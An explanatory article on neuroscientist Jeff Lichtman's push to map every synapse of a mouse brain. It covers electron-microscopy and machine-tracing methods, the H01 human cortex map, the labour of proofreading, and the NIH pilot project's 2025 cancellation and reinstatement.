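# Jeff Lichtman and the effort to map a whole mouse brain

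## The case for mapping a whole mouse brain, 2004 to 2020

Jeff Lichtman is an American neuroscientist at Harvard University who wants to map every connection between the nerve cells of a mouse brain. Neuroscientists call such a map a connectome, and the making and study of these maps connectomics. Nobody has yet completed a connectome for any mammal. Lichtman and 24 colleagues argued publicly for a mouse connectome in 2020. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded a pilot project in 2023, then cancelled it in 2025.

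A nerve cell, or neuron, has a cell body from which thin branches grow. The bushy ones, the dendrites, receive signals. The axon, usually a single long fibre, carries the cell's signal away, sometimes to the other side of the brain or down the spinal cord. A synapse is the contact at which one neuron passes a signal to another. If the combined signals reaching the dendrites are strong enough, the cell sends an electrical pulse along its axon. In a 2024 podcast interview, *Jeff Lichtman on the Wiring Diagram of the Brain*, Lichtman told Carroll that each neuron in a human brain receives input from on the order of 10,000 others and sends output to about 10,000 more.

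Lichtman received his MD and PhD from Washington University in St. Louis in 1980 and stayed there until he moved to Harvard in 2004, according to the Lichtman Lab's *Jeff W. Lichtman, MD, PhD*. His interest in wiring goes back to his doctoral work on a cluster of nerve cells outside the brain. He recalled in Bitesize Bio's *Jeff W. Lichtman (Harvard University)* that he found a single axon contacting each of these cells in the adult, but several in the young animal. The growing nervous system therefore discards connections as well as making them. Lichtman came to suspect that experience selects which connections survive and that a lasting memory is a particular pattern of these surviving connections, which would mean that studying memory requires seeing the wiring.

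### From coloured labels to electron microscopes

For most of the history of neuroscience, researchers could see very little of the brain's wiring. In the 1880s the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal began drawing neurons using a stain that darkens about 1% of the cells in a piece of brain, at random. Staining so few cells was useful because a single dark cell is easy to draw against a clear background, while staining all of them produces a solid brown mass.

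Brainbow, which Lichtman and his Harvard colleagues published in 2007, was an attempt to label every cell and still tell the cells apart. *Mapping mammalian synaptic connectivity* (2013) describes the mechanism. The researchers insert several copies of a stretch of DNA into the mouse genome, each with genes for fluorescent proteins of different colours. An enzyme then rearranges each copy at random, which determines the colour that copy produces. These colours combine to give the cell its hue, much as a television pixel mixes red, green and blue. The Lichtman Lab says that over a hundred hues can be distinguished.

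The method worked well in the nerves outside the brain, but inside the brain the fibres lie too close together. As Bloss and Hunt (2019) point out in *Revealing the Synaptic Hodology of Mammalian Neural Circuits With Multiscale Neurocartography*, the finest axons are thinner than a traditional light microscope can resolve. Neighbouring fibres therefore blur into each other whatever their colours. Lichtman joked to Carroll that Brainbow had been "tremendously useful as screensavers". Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, have since traced circuits down to single synapses with a light microscope, but in the 2000s only electron microscopes could do this, and Lichtman switched to them.

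Lichtman's laboratory adopted serial-section electron microscopy, an established technique in which researchers cut tissue into very thin slices, image each one with electrons and stack the images into a volume. The laboratory automated much of this process. *Imaging ATUM ultrathin section libraries with WaferMapper* (Hayworth, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure the group used at the time.

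To prepare the tissue, the researchers first preserve it with aldehydes and then soak it in osmium, a heavy metal that binds to the membranes around cells. Lead and uranium can add contrast. Heavy atoms deflect electrons strongly, so the membranes stand out in the image as outlines. The researchers then embed the tissue in hard resin, because soft tissue would not survive the later steps.

A diamond knife shaves the block into slices about 30 nanometres thick, roughly a thousandth of the width of a neuron's cell body. Each slice floats off the blade onto a small trough of water, where a moving plastic tape picks it up. Before this machine existed, people fished the slices out by hand and lost some. The tape collects 1,000 to 10,000 slices a day unattended. The researchers cut the tape into strips, stick them to silicon wafers and put the wafers into a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps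 a beam across each slice and records the surface point by point. A library of 10,000 slices fits in a desk drawer, and the group can image any slice again.

The remaining step is to trace the cells from slice to slice. In the Carroll interview, Lichtman compares a slice to a cut through a bowl of spaghetti and meatballs. The meatballs are cell bodies, the spaghetti is axons and dendrites, and a single slice shows only cut ends. In the next slice, 30 nanometres deeper, a fibre running straight down appears in the same place, and a slanting one appears slightly to the side. By colouring in the same fibre's outline on slice after slice, a person recovers its three-dimensional shape and finds the synapses along it. People did all of this by hand at first, and software trained on their tracings later took over most of it.

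Hayworth and colleagues also calculated how long the method would take. Their example was a block of mouse brain measuring 0.5 by 2.5 by 3 millimetres, large enough to hold one visual pathway. It would yield 17,000 slices and, with pixels 5 nanometres across, 5 petabytes of images (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes, and a laptop's drive holds about one terabyte). Cutting the slices would take a few days, but imaging them with a single microscope recording 10 million pixels a second would take more than 15 years. In 2014 they proposed imaging only the parts that mattered for a given question, which would not work for a connectome because it has to include everything.

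### From worm to mouse

Brains differ so much in size that mapping one species' brain does little to show that the next can be mapped. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, and its map, published in 1986, took about a decade of tracing by hand. A fruit fly's brain has around 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), which presented the first complete map of a fly's brain. Bloss and Hunt put the mouse brain at 75 million neurons and a trillion synapses in about 500 cubic millimetres. The human brain has some 86 billion neurons and is around 2,000 times the size of the mouse's. Estimates of its synapses run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

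Volume matters more than cell count for a microscope. Gomez-Marin (2021) calculates in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* that, at a scale of one centimetre per 1,000 cubic micrometres of brain, the worm's brain would span an airline seat and the mouse's would stretch from Boston to Lisbon.

When Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) reviewed the field in *Connectomes* in September 2026, researchers had comprehensive maps of the worm, the fly and the larval zebrafish. They had only partial maps for mice and humans, including the map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex that Lichtman's laboratory and Google released in 2021.

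### "The Mind of a Mouse"

*The Mind of a Mouse*, a commentary by Abbott, Bock and colleagues published in *Cell* in September 2020, proposed mapping the whole mouse brain. Lichtman and Viren Jain of Google were its corresponding authors. The title came from the running head of the worm paper, "The Mind of a Worm". The group also saw a policy opportunity, because NIH's *The Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Initiative 2.0* (2019) had listed a comprehensive map of the entire mouse brain among its examples of "transformative projects". That endorsement was not wholly independent, since five of the commentary's 25 authors had sat on the committee behind the NIH report, as they disclosed.

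Abbott and colleagues argued that a mouse brain can teach researchers a good deal about people, because all mammals share many of the same brain regions, the long-range pathways between them and much of the organisation within them. They also believed a mouse connectome was technically feasible "in the near future", while a human one was not. Laboratories also keep many strains of mice that model human brain disorders. Lichtman told Carroll that fine structure decays soon after death and that most donated human brains reach the preservative 20 or 40 hours too late, whereas researchers can preserve a mouse brain while it is still fresh.

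The argument for mapping a whole brain rests on the length of axons. In 2020 neuroscientists could already follow single axons across an entire mouse brain with light microscopes, but they could see only which region an axon entered, not which of the many cell types there it connected to. Electron microscopy of a small block shows the local synapses, but many of the axons that form them come from outside the block, so their origins can't be traced. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome Part 2* (2021), one large neuron of the mouse cortex, from the tip of its axon to the tip of a dendrite, is about as long as an entire fly brain. Only a map of the whole brain at synaptic resolution would show every neuron's inputs and outputs. This seems the strongest part of the commentary, because no number of separate samples can provide the same information.

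Abbott and colleagues expected the map to serve as a census of cell types and a baseline for later maps of other mice. Differences between animals might show how experience changes wiring. Mapping might also show what is wrong in conditions such as autism and schizophrenia, for which pathologists looking at ordinary brain sections have found no clear cause. If the fault lies in the connections, a single section would not reveal it. They write that wiring disorders "surely" account for at least some chronic disorders of brain function, though a map of one normal mouse could not test that. Comparison would need more maps, which they expected to be far cheaper once the equipment existed.

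They also hoped that a map of a mouse brain would help engineers build artificial intelligence that had broader abilities, learned from fewer examples and used less energy. AI systems have become broadly capable since 2020 without a map of any mammalian brain, but such a map could still help engineers reduce the energy they use.

The case for mapping a whole brain also rests on a comparison with genomics and astronomy, where scientists keep returning to the same genome or sky survey with new questions. Lichtman told Carroll that sceptics had doubted the human genome was worth sequencing, and that nobody had foreseen most of its later uses. Results in the fly, at least, support his argument. Abbott and colleagues counted more than 40 papers with new findings from fly connectomics, and about half the cells in the largest reconstruction then available had been unknown. Kyllmann and Keesey describe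 a later case in which the wiring of a family of visual neurons called Dm3 revealed a third subtype and led researchers to predict that the circuit detects shapes. Recordings from living flies then confirmed the prediction.

In a paper replying to the commentary, Gomez-Marin rejects the comparison. He argues that the promoters of the genome project promised medical miracles and failed to deliver them, and that connectomics is repeating the pattern. He says that a map of synapses describes one level of the brain, and that explaining behaviour or thought from it requires a theory that nobody has supplied. He responds to the commentary's prediction that a connectome will raise unanticipated questions with "That time will tell is not an argument." He also objects that a large project uses up funds and talent that other research could have had.

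His first objection applies more to the commentary's title than to its text. Abbott and colleagues call making sense of a mammalian brain a "supreme challenge" that will need new theory, and Lichtman says repeatedly that describing a brain is different from understanding it. The objection about money is harder to answer. The fly connectome has generated hypotheses that turned out to be right, but a mouse brain has some 700 times as many neurons as a fly's, and the commentary estimated that mapping the first one would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

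### A million terabytes and no room for error

Abbott and colleagues estimated that the project would produce about a million terabytes of data, or one exabyte, probably more than any earlier project in biology. Dividing the mouse brain's 500 cubic millimetres into cubes 8 nanometres on a side, and storing one byte of brightness for each, gives almost 1,000 petabytes, the figure in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020). A human brain would produce zettabytes, each a billion terabytes.

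Each technical obstacle listed in the commentary is a research problem of its own. The stain, for example, has to reach the middle of the brain evenly. Hayworth and colleagues had already warned that most staining recipes were not designed to penetrate even a few hundred micrometres, and a mouse brain is about 10 millimetres thick. The Simons Foundation reported that Lichtman's group resorted to X-rays to check how far the metal in the stain had soaked in.

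A whole brain has to be sliced with almost no loss of tissue. The diamond knives of the time were 4 millimetres long, too short for a whole brain, and sawing the brain into smaller blocks destroys tissue along every cut. Hayworth and colleagues could tolerate one or two damaged slices in a hundred, provided they were not consecutive. A brain 10 millimetres thick makes more than 300,000 slices, so the same rate would spoil thousands of them. At each gap a tracer, human or machine, may switch from one axon to its neighbour and follow the wrong one into another part of the brain. Kristen Harris, a neuroscientist at the University of Texas at Austin and a co-author of the commentary, told the Simons Foundation that such an error would be "a catastrophic failure".

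Speed was another problem. At the rate Hayworth and colleagues assumed in 2014, one microscope would need about 2,000 years to image a whole mouse brain. By 2020 Lichtman had a microscope that scanned with 61 beams at once, but he told Bitesize Bio that taking the images was still his bottleneck. Winfried Denk, another co-author, estimated in 2021 that imaging would take at least three years, even if everything went perfectly the first time. John Ngai, who directed the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, thought the whole job would take "a decade or two" with existing technology. Bloss and Hunt had been more pessimistic in 2019, writing that a mammalian connectome might not be feasible for decades. None of these researchers had tried to map a whole mouse brain, and their estimates differed by a factor of several.

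Computers would have to align the images, trace the cells and find the synapses across the entire exabyte, far more than people could check by eye. Jain expected the algorithms to be ready by the time the biologists had data for them.

No university laboratory could assemble all this. "It's too big a project for any individual to take on," Lichtman told the Simons Foundation. The commentary called for a consortium of academic, philanthropic and corporate partners. The NIH and the US Department of Energy, which had the supercomputers, planned a series of workshops in 2021 to decide what to build and which mouse to map. Engineers at Google, one corporate partner, were already tracing the cells in Lichtman's sample of human cortex.

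## Work with Google on tracing neurons by machine, 2018 to 2026

Google has had a connectomics team since about 2014, according to Marini's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* (2024). In Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018), the team released its main tracing program as open source and said it aimed for full automation. The team and Lichtman's laboratory together produced H01, a reconstruction of the sample of human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) announced the data, and the full analysis appeared in *Science* in 2024.

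### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

The tissue came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. To reach the source of her seizures in the hippocampus, surgeons had to remove a piece of the temporal cortex above it. Hospitals normally discard such pieces. Fresh human brain tissue is scarce because surgeons rarely take brain biopsies except from tumours. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) saw the discarded pieces as another source. The sample went into preservative quickly and looked normal under a light microscope, but the researchers could not rule out that years of epilepsy, or the drugs for it, had altered its finer structure.

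They cut a slab about 3 millimetres long, 2 wide and 0.17 thick into 5,019 slices. Lichtman's 61-beam microscope imaged each slice with pixels 4 nanometres across, producing more than 300 gigabytes of data per slice. Software stitched 196 million image tiles together and warped each slice to fit its neighbours. The finished volume came to 1.4 petabytes. The slab reaches through all six layers of the cortex, but the speed of the microscopy limited its thickness, so many axons leave it after a short distance.

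H01 contains about 57,000 cells. Of these, 16,087 are neurons, 32,315 are glia, the brain's supporting cells, and most of the rest belong to blood vessels. Software detected about 150 million synapses. When people checked a selection of axons, they found that the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and 35% of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to fire.

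### Tracing by flood-filling

Google's tracing program is a flood-filling network, a method introduced in *Flood-Filling Networks* (2016). This neural network is trained on hand tracings and fills in one object at a time, somewhat like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program.

The program starts from a seed, a single point inside a cell. The network takes a small block of the image around the seed and estimates the probability that each point in the block belongs to the same cell. The program shifts the block towards an edge where that probability is high, and the network estimates again, with its earlier estimates as part of the input. The filled region grows along the axon or dendrite until there are no more likely points to add. The program then picks a new seed in unfilled tissue and repeats the process until it has covered the whole volume.

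This first pass is conservative and leaves each neuron in many fragments. Shapson-Coe and colleagues later counted errors in 104 H01 neurons. These consisted of 365,404 fragments, about 3,500 per neuron, and only 13 of them wrongly combined different cells. A second pass joins the fragments. For each pair of neighbours, the program starts a new fill from a seed in each, and joins the two if the fills agree. Another network then labels points along each assembled cell as axon, dendrite or some other part. If a stretch of axon appears to turn into a dendrite, the program probably joined two cells by mistake, so it cuts them apart there.

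Google built other tools to handle the results. TensorStore stores and processes very large image volumes and lets a program read one small region without loading the rest. Neuroglancer displays the volumes and the traced cells in a web browser. SegCLR identifies the type of cell, or the part of a cell, from its shape and internal structure. Shapson-Coe and colleagues used it to tell apart two kinds of glia that look alike, though about a third of those cells remained unclassified.

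### Splits and merges

Tracing software makes two kinds of error. A false split leaves one cell in separate pieces, and a false merge joins pieces of different cells. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) attribute both to irregularities in the images. People correct the errors by comparing the traced shapes with the original images, a process researchers call proofreading.

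Software that joins fragments more readily makes fewer splits but more merges. Shapson-Coe and colleagues released two versions of H01, one of which joined fragments more readily than the other. In the 104 neurons, that version needed an average of 400 merge corrections and 238 split corrections per cell, while the more cautious version needed 257 and 504. The team based its analysis on the cautious version, even though it needed more corrections in total.

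A merge usually does more harm than a split because it adds false connections to the map, while a split only leaves out true ones. If the software joins neuron A's axon to a passing axon from neuron B, every synapse beyond the join appears to come from A, and anyone tracing the circuit through A is led to cells it never touches. One cortical axon can form more than ten thousand synapses, so a single bad join can create thousands of false connections.

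Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, measured tracing errors in MICrONS, a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. They compared the automatic tracing of 122 excitatory neurons with versions that people had corrected. Only 13% of the synapses the software had assigned to those neurons' axons belonged to them. They also found over 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons connected by four or more synapses in the original tracing, but about 97% of these pairs resulted from merge errors.

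### What H01 revealed

Strong connections of this kind are also one of H01's main findings. When an axon contacted another cell in the sample, it made just one synapse in 96.5% of cases, but a few axons made dozens on the same cell. Most of these counts come from tracing that nobody had corrected. Shapson-Coe and colleagues argue that the counts are probably too low, because splits leave out some of an axon's synapses. Merges could make the counts too high, as they did in MICrONS.

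The firmest evidence comes from two axons that the researchers proofread. One made 53 synapses on a single inhibitory neuron, and the other made 30 on one of the neurons it connected to. When the researchers simulated axons that formed the same number of synapses at random on the dendrites within reach, strong connections were much rarer than in the tissue. Very strong connections therefore exist in human cortex, but it is less certain how common they are.

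The sample also contained 876 triangular neurons, most of them in the deep layers, each with one unusually large dendrite near its base. Most of these dendrites pointed in one of two mirror-image directions, a pattern nobody had described before. Its function is unknown. Some axons had coiled into large knots. Because the tissue came from only one patient, the researchers could not tell whether the knots were a sign of disease or just rare.

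Neurons in H01 were also nearly ten times sparser than in comparable mouse cortex. When Lichtman told Marini that a mouse brain is "a miniature version of a human brain", he was describing how the tissue looks in an electron microscope. The comparison is less accurate for cell density.

### The labour of proofreading

The 104 neurons used to count errors in H01 are less than 1% of those in the sample. They needed about 760 corrections each in the version chosen for analysis. At that rate, the whole sample would need about 12 million corrections. Shapson-Coe and colleagues concluded that no single laboratory could proofread it all, and they set up a website where anyone can apply to help.

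*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full-time proofreader on MICrONS could make 400 to 600 edits a week when extending axons. At 500 a week, 12 million corrections would take one person about 460 years.

MICrONS was the work of Princeton University, the Allen Institute for Brain Science, Baylor College of Medicine and others. They first recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons in one piece of a mouse's brain while the mouse watched videos, then mapped that piece. Cutting it into nearly 28,000 slices took 12 days, with people on watch around the clock. Five microscopes then imaged the slices in about six months. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million detected synapses.

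Proofreading has taken longer. By September 2024 people and software had made 1,046,656 edits. Of the 84,035 neurons they had separated from one another, only 1,433 had proofread axons, and some of those were still incomplete. Most of the remaining work is on axons, because the software traced the thicker dendrites far more accurately. It had assigned 99% of the synapses on dendrites to the right cell before anyone corrected its work.

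Only much smaller nervous systems have been thoroughly proofread in full so far. In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google and other partners published a map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. The map came out of a decade-long partnership, and people spent years checking and labelling the cells. H01 and MICrONS each contain more synapses than the fly, but experts have verified the whole fly map. A mouse brain has about 8,000 times as many synapses as this fly.

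### Reducing the labour

Some of the new tools correct errors after the tracing is done. NEURD, the software that Celii and colleagues tested on MICrONS, searches for shapes that real neurons rarely have, such as an axon that doubles back sharply towards its cell body, and cuts the cell there. In the 122 mouse neurons, it raised the share of axon synapses that were real from 13% to 87%, but it also removed about 40% of the real ones. Researchers who need only a reliable sample of connections can accept that loss, but a connectome has to include all of them. The researchers therefore applied only the most reliable kinds of correction to the public map without human review. They made nearly 150,000 of these corrections. Proofreaders had agreed with 95% to 99% of such cuts.

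*Autoproof* (2025) describes software that learned from the corrections people had already made to the map of the male fly. It delivered 90% of the benefit of one proofreading procedure at 80% lower cost. It also attached 200,000 stray fragments to neurons, which would have taken a proofreader about four years. These results come from an insect, and axons in a mammal's brain are much longer.

PATHFINDER, Google's newest tracing system, is designed to prevent the errors. It starts with small fragments, compares different ways of joining them and uses a neural network to rate how plausible each resulting shape is for a neuron. On a block of mouse cortex in which people had proofread every axon, it made about a tenth as many axon errors as the best earlier software. Its developers calculated that this could make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than previously estimated.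 The test images came from a microscope that used ions to strip away a few nanometres of tissue at a time, which reveals more detail in depth than H01's 34-nanometre slices. The improvement may be smaller on images like H01's.

The PATHFINDER network that judges shapes needs many examples, and proofread neurons are scarce. *MoGen* (2026), by Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, describes a program that learned from mouse axons to generate realistic synthetic fragments. PATHFINDER's network learns from both plausible shapes and wrongly joined ones, and the researchers replaced 10% of the wrongly joined examples with synthetic ones. Reconstruction errors in the mouse cortex fell by 4.4%, from 0.795 to 0.760 per millimetre of axon. The researchers estimate that this would save up to 157 person-years of proofreading in a whole mouse brain.

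If proofreading time falls in proportion to the number of errors, the estimated saving of 157 person-years is 4.4% of the total, and about 3,400 person-years of work would remain. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of axons and dendrites, and at PATHFINDER's error rate people would still have to correct millions of errors in it.

E11 Bio, a research organisation in California, has tried to make the cells themselves easier to tell apart. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that revives the idea behind Brainbow, Lichtman's method of colouring neurons, but uses protein tags instead of colours. Viruses carry the genes for 18 different tags into the brain, and each infected neuron produces a random combination of them, which serves as its code. This gives up to 262,144 codes.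 The researchers swell the tissue to five times its width so that a light microscope can show fine detail, then stain and image the tags over several rounds. Two fragments on either side of a gap probably belong to one neuron if they carry the same code, and a code that changes partway along a fragment probably means that the software has merged two neurons.

Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, tested PRISM on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus. With PRISM's protein barcodes, software could trace a neuron eight times as far before making an error as with a single fluorescent label. It also reconnected axons and dendrites across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres, which would be valuable in a brain with damaged or missing slices. The eightfold gain was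 over another light-microscopy label, so it does not show that PRISM is more accurate than PATHFINDER is on electron microscope images.

E11 Bio (2024) expected PRISM to make mapping a whole brain at least 100 times cheaper. So far the method traces only the neurons the viruses have labelled, and a complete connectome would need tags in almost every cell. A mouse brain also has nearly 300 times as many neurons as there are codes. Many neurons would have to share a code, and the software would still need their shapes and positions to tell them apart.

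## The NIH-funded mouse hippocampus project, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 the NIH awarded Lichtman and his partners $30 million over five years to map part of a mouse brain. According to The Harvard Gazette's *Human brain seems impossible to map. What if we started with mice?*, Harvard and Princeton added $3 million. The partners planned to map about 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory and navigation. This is about ten times the volume of H01 or MICrONS, but only 2% of a mouse brain. (The Gazette also prints "10-square-millimeter", an error for cubic.) Januszewski (2023), in *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain*, gave a range of 10 to 15 cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3%.

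Lichtman called the project "a proof-of-concept prequel to doing a whole mouse brain" in an interview that Mindplex quoted. The team told the NIH it would track measures such as the speed of a single microscope to work out whether mapping a whole brain was feasible and what it would cost. Januszewski compared the plan to the early Human Genome Project, when scientists spent years sequencing a small portion of the genome while refining the technology for the rest.

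The researchers also chose the hippocampus for a medical reason. Some of the earliest damage in Alzheimer's disease occurs there, according to the McGovern Institute's *BRAIN CONNECTS supports research projects aimed at mapping the brain's connections* (2023).

### The programme and the partners

The award was one of 11 in the first round of BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme for mapping connections across whole brains that the NIH expected to cost $150 million over five years. Five grants were for mapping the mouse brain with electron microscopes, three for tracing neurons with genetic barcodes, and three for imaging the brains of people and other primates. The NIH wanted methods cheap enough for researchers around the world to map many brains. Besides Lichtman's team, it funded a second centre for whole-mouse-brain connectomics, led by the Allen Institute. That centre received $5.6 million in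 the 2024 fiscal year, according to NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS*.

Harvard and Princeton were to image the tissue. Google's connectomics team, under Viren Jain, was to trace the cells and help publish the map, and it took no money from the NIH. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University was to build a platform for other scientists to use the results. It also planned to bring in a training scheme in which undergraduates check the software's tracing, as they had done for MICrONS. The other partners were MIT, Cambridge University and the Allen Institute, with advisers from the Janelia Research Campus.

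Aravinthan Samuel, a Harvard physicist, led a separate BRAIN CONNECTS grant to make the imaging faster and cheaper, and Lichtman also took part. Few institutions own a microscope suited to connectomics, so Samuel's team set out to modify an ordinary scanning electron microscope. Harvard MCB's *Jeff Lichtman Awarded NIH BRAIN Initiative Grant to Map Entire Mouse Brain* describes a machine that scans quickly at low resolution and software that infers the wiring from those scans. Yaron Meirovitch, who designed the imaging software, told Johns Hopkins APL that the goal was to let every neuroscience laboratory use connectomics routinely.

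### Thicker slices and an ion beam

The team planned to start with a whole mouse brain, although it would map only a small part of it. The project's abstract, as reproduced in *Brain Connects*, an entry in HigherGov's database of US government awards, lists whole-brain staining among the advances the work required. The pilot would therefore have tested whether the stain could evenly reach the middle of the brain, one of the obstacles Abbott and colleagues listed in 2020. The researchers would then use an X-ray scan of the whole brain to locate the hippocampal formation, so that they knew which tissue to image.

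Next they would cut the tissue into slices much thicker than the 30 nanometres that Lichtman's laboratory had used before. This kind of electron microscope images only the surface of a slice, so it would miss most of a thick one. Ion-beam milling exposes the rest by removing the surface a few nanometres at a time.

*Gas Cluster Ion Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy* describes the version of the method that researchers at Janelia Research Campus developed. They cut slices between 100 nanometres and 1 micrometre thick, lay them on a silicon wafer, and image the top of each slice with the microscope. A broad beam of argon clusters, each about 2,000 atoms, then hits the whole wafer at a glancing angle and removes the top few nanometres of every slice. The researchers repeat the imaging and milling until nothing is left of the slices. In Janelia's prototype each layer was 4 nanometres deep, so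 a slice 1 micrometre thick needs 250 rounds. Software stacks the layers from each slice and then joins one slice to the next.

Lichtman's team adopted milling mainly to reduce the distortion from cutting very thin slices. Each thin slice deforms a little differently, so software had to warp the slices of H01 to make them fit together. Layers milled from one thick slice should need less of this correction, because the slice stays fixed to the wafer throughout.

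Thicker slices also mean fewer cuts at which a tracer can lose an axon. A whole mouse brain cut at 1 micrometre would make about 10,000 slices instead of more than 300,000. Finally, closely spaced layers make a thin axon easier to follow, and PATHFINDER got its low error rate on milled tissue.

Microscopes with a focused ion beam offer fine detail in depth, but they are slow because they image with a single electron beam. Multibeam microscopes are fast only on wide, flat samples, which a focused ion beam cannot mill. The broad argon beam was meant to combine the speed of multibeam imaging with the depth resolution of a focused ion beam.

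Milling destroys each layer after it is imaged, whereas Lichtman's laboratory could re-image its old slices. If an image is out of focus and nobody notices before the next round of milling, the layer can't be imaged again. This makes the quality checks in the team's plan much more important than they were for H01.

Two 91-beam microscopes, one at Harvard and one at Princeton, were to do the imaging. The Gazette reported that the team expected up to 50 terabytes of images a day during the first half of the project. It put the total at about 10,000 terabytes, while Januszewski put it at 25,000. For the middle of his range of volumes, his figure works out at roughly 2 petabytes per cubic millimetre, the same density that gives an exabyte for the whole brain. The Gazette's figure works out at half that density. At 50 terabytes a day, the smaller total would take 200 days to record and the larger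 one 500. Half of a five-year project is about 900 days, so the plan left ample room for slower running and breakdowns.

Software would then compress the images, assemble them into one volume and label the neurons, glia, blood vessels, synapses and myelin, the fatty insulation around many axons. Google intended to keep improving its flood-filling networks for the tracing. After people had proofread the result, the team would align it with the Allen Institute's mouse brain atlas so that researchers could compare the wiring with other data, such as which genes are active in each type of cell. The team also wanted to use the wiring to test and improve models of how the hippocampal formation supports memory and navigation. Anyone would be able to view, analyse or proofread the map online for free.

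Proofreading looks like the least realistic part of the 2023 plan. A year later, people had corrected only a small fraction of the axons in MICrONS, which has a tenth of the planned map's volume. The team could not have finished a thoroughly corrected map by 2028 at that pace, so the project depended on tracing software becoming much more accurate.

### The cancellation in 2025

The Trump administration began freezing and terminating Harvard's federal research funding in April 2025. Many of the university's scientists received termination notices in May, and The Harvard Crimson reported their anger at how abrupt the cuts were. The cuts included both of Harvard's BRAIN CONNECTS grants, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*.

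The Department of Health and Human Services gave its reason in a press release, accusing Harvard of failing "to confront the pervasive race discrimination and anti-Semitic harassment plaguing its campus". By then the government had frozen or terminated more than $3.2 billion in grants and contracts at the university.

The Transmitter reported that the two cancelled grants were worth more than $4 million, with $3.3 million for Lichtman's and $1.1 million for Samuel's. These figures cover only the previous year's awards. The NIH had planned to spend $30 million on Lichtman's project by 2028, so the loss could have been several times larger.

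Much of the harm was to researchers outside Harvard. Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist and project partner, pointed out that investigators at several other institutions were also responsible for the work. Ila Fiete of MIT, another partner, said that Harvard and Princeton were already building the microscopes and that hippocampus researchers had been waiting for the data. She called the cancellation "a big blow for the field". John Maunsell, a neurobiologist at the University of Chicago who was not part of the project, worried more about the wider pattern, since the budgets of the NIH and its BRAIN Initiative had also been cut.

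Harvard announced on 16 May that it would spend $250 million of its own money on research that had lost federal grants. From July, scientists first had to use up most of their other outside funding. The university would then help cover up to 80% of the lost money until June 2026. Seung hoped for some of this bridge funding but said it would last only a limited time. The partners also looked into moving the grant to another institution.

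The universities working under Harvard's grants had less protection. In June, Harvard told them that any further spending on the terminated grants would be at their own financial risk, according to a later message from Daley, Joncas and colleagues at Harvard Medical School.

### Reinstatement and what has appeared since

On 3 September 2025, federal judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Harvard for exercising its right to free speech. She ordered the government to restore all the terminated funding. The White House immediately said it would appeal, but agencies began to send notices of reinstatement, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Research Funding Will Resume, Government Signals*. By mid-October, Daley and colleagues reported, agencies had reinstated most of the more than 900 terminated awards and paid the vast majority of the costs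 researchers had incurred on them.

Lichtman's award was probably one of those reinstated. On 5 September 2025, HigherGov listed it as ongoing, with an end date of August 2028 and $21.5 million committed by then. ScienceDex's *Jeff W Lichtman* page, which compiles NIH data, shows third-year awards of $3.7 million for Lichtman's project and $1.1 million for Samuel's in fiscal year 2025.

These entries record what the NIH had promised, which in 2025 differed from what it had paid. The Harvard Crimson reported that the NIH had started issuing some awards to Harvard in July, but officials from the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting group, used their control of the payment system to block the money. The payments Harvard confirmed in October are better evidence of what the NIH paid, but Harvard's message does not list individual awards, so it is still unclear how much Lichtman's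 project received and when.

Even after its funding was restored, the project could not simply pick up where it had stopped. Harvard told its scientists to resume work but avoid new multi-year commitments, and it kept its hiring freeze. Both restrictions are awkward for a project that needs engineers to keep two unusual microscopes running for years. In November, The Harvard Crimson was still asking whether researchers could rely on federal support, in *Harvard's Funds Are Back. Can Its Scientists Trust the Government Again?* (2025).

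At least one of the microscopes seems to exist. Seung Lab's undated page *Welcome to the Connectomic Era* says that Princeton has a multibeam scanning electron microscope and that the laboratory is taking part in the NIH project. It does not say whether the microscope has imaged milled tissue from the hippocampal formation. The laboratory has also stopped developing its own image-analysis software and handed that work to a company, Zetta AI.

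The nearest thing to published data from the project is Pyr's *Mouse Hippocampal CA3 Dataset*, a much smaller map. It covers 0.1 cubic millimetres of CA3, one part of the hippocampus, and contains more than 36 million synapses. By October 2024 people had proofread most of the neurons whose cell bodies lie inside it, about 2,000 in all. Using the map, the researchers traced over 55,000 mossy fibres, the axons that bring signals into CA3 from a neighbouring region, and found that the main neurons of CA3 share more of these inputs than they would if the connections were random.

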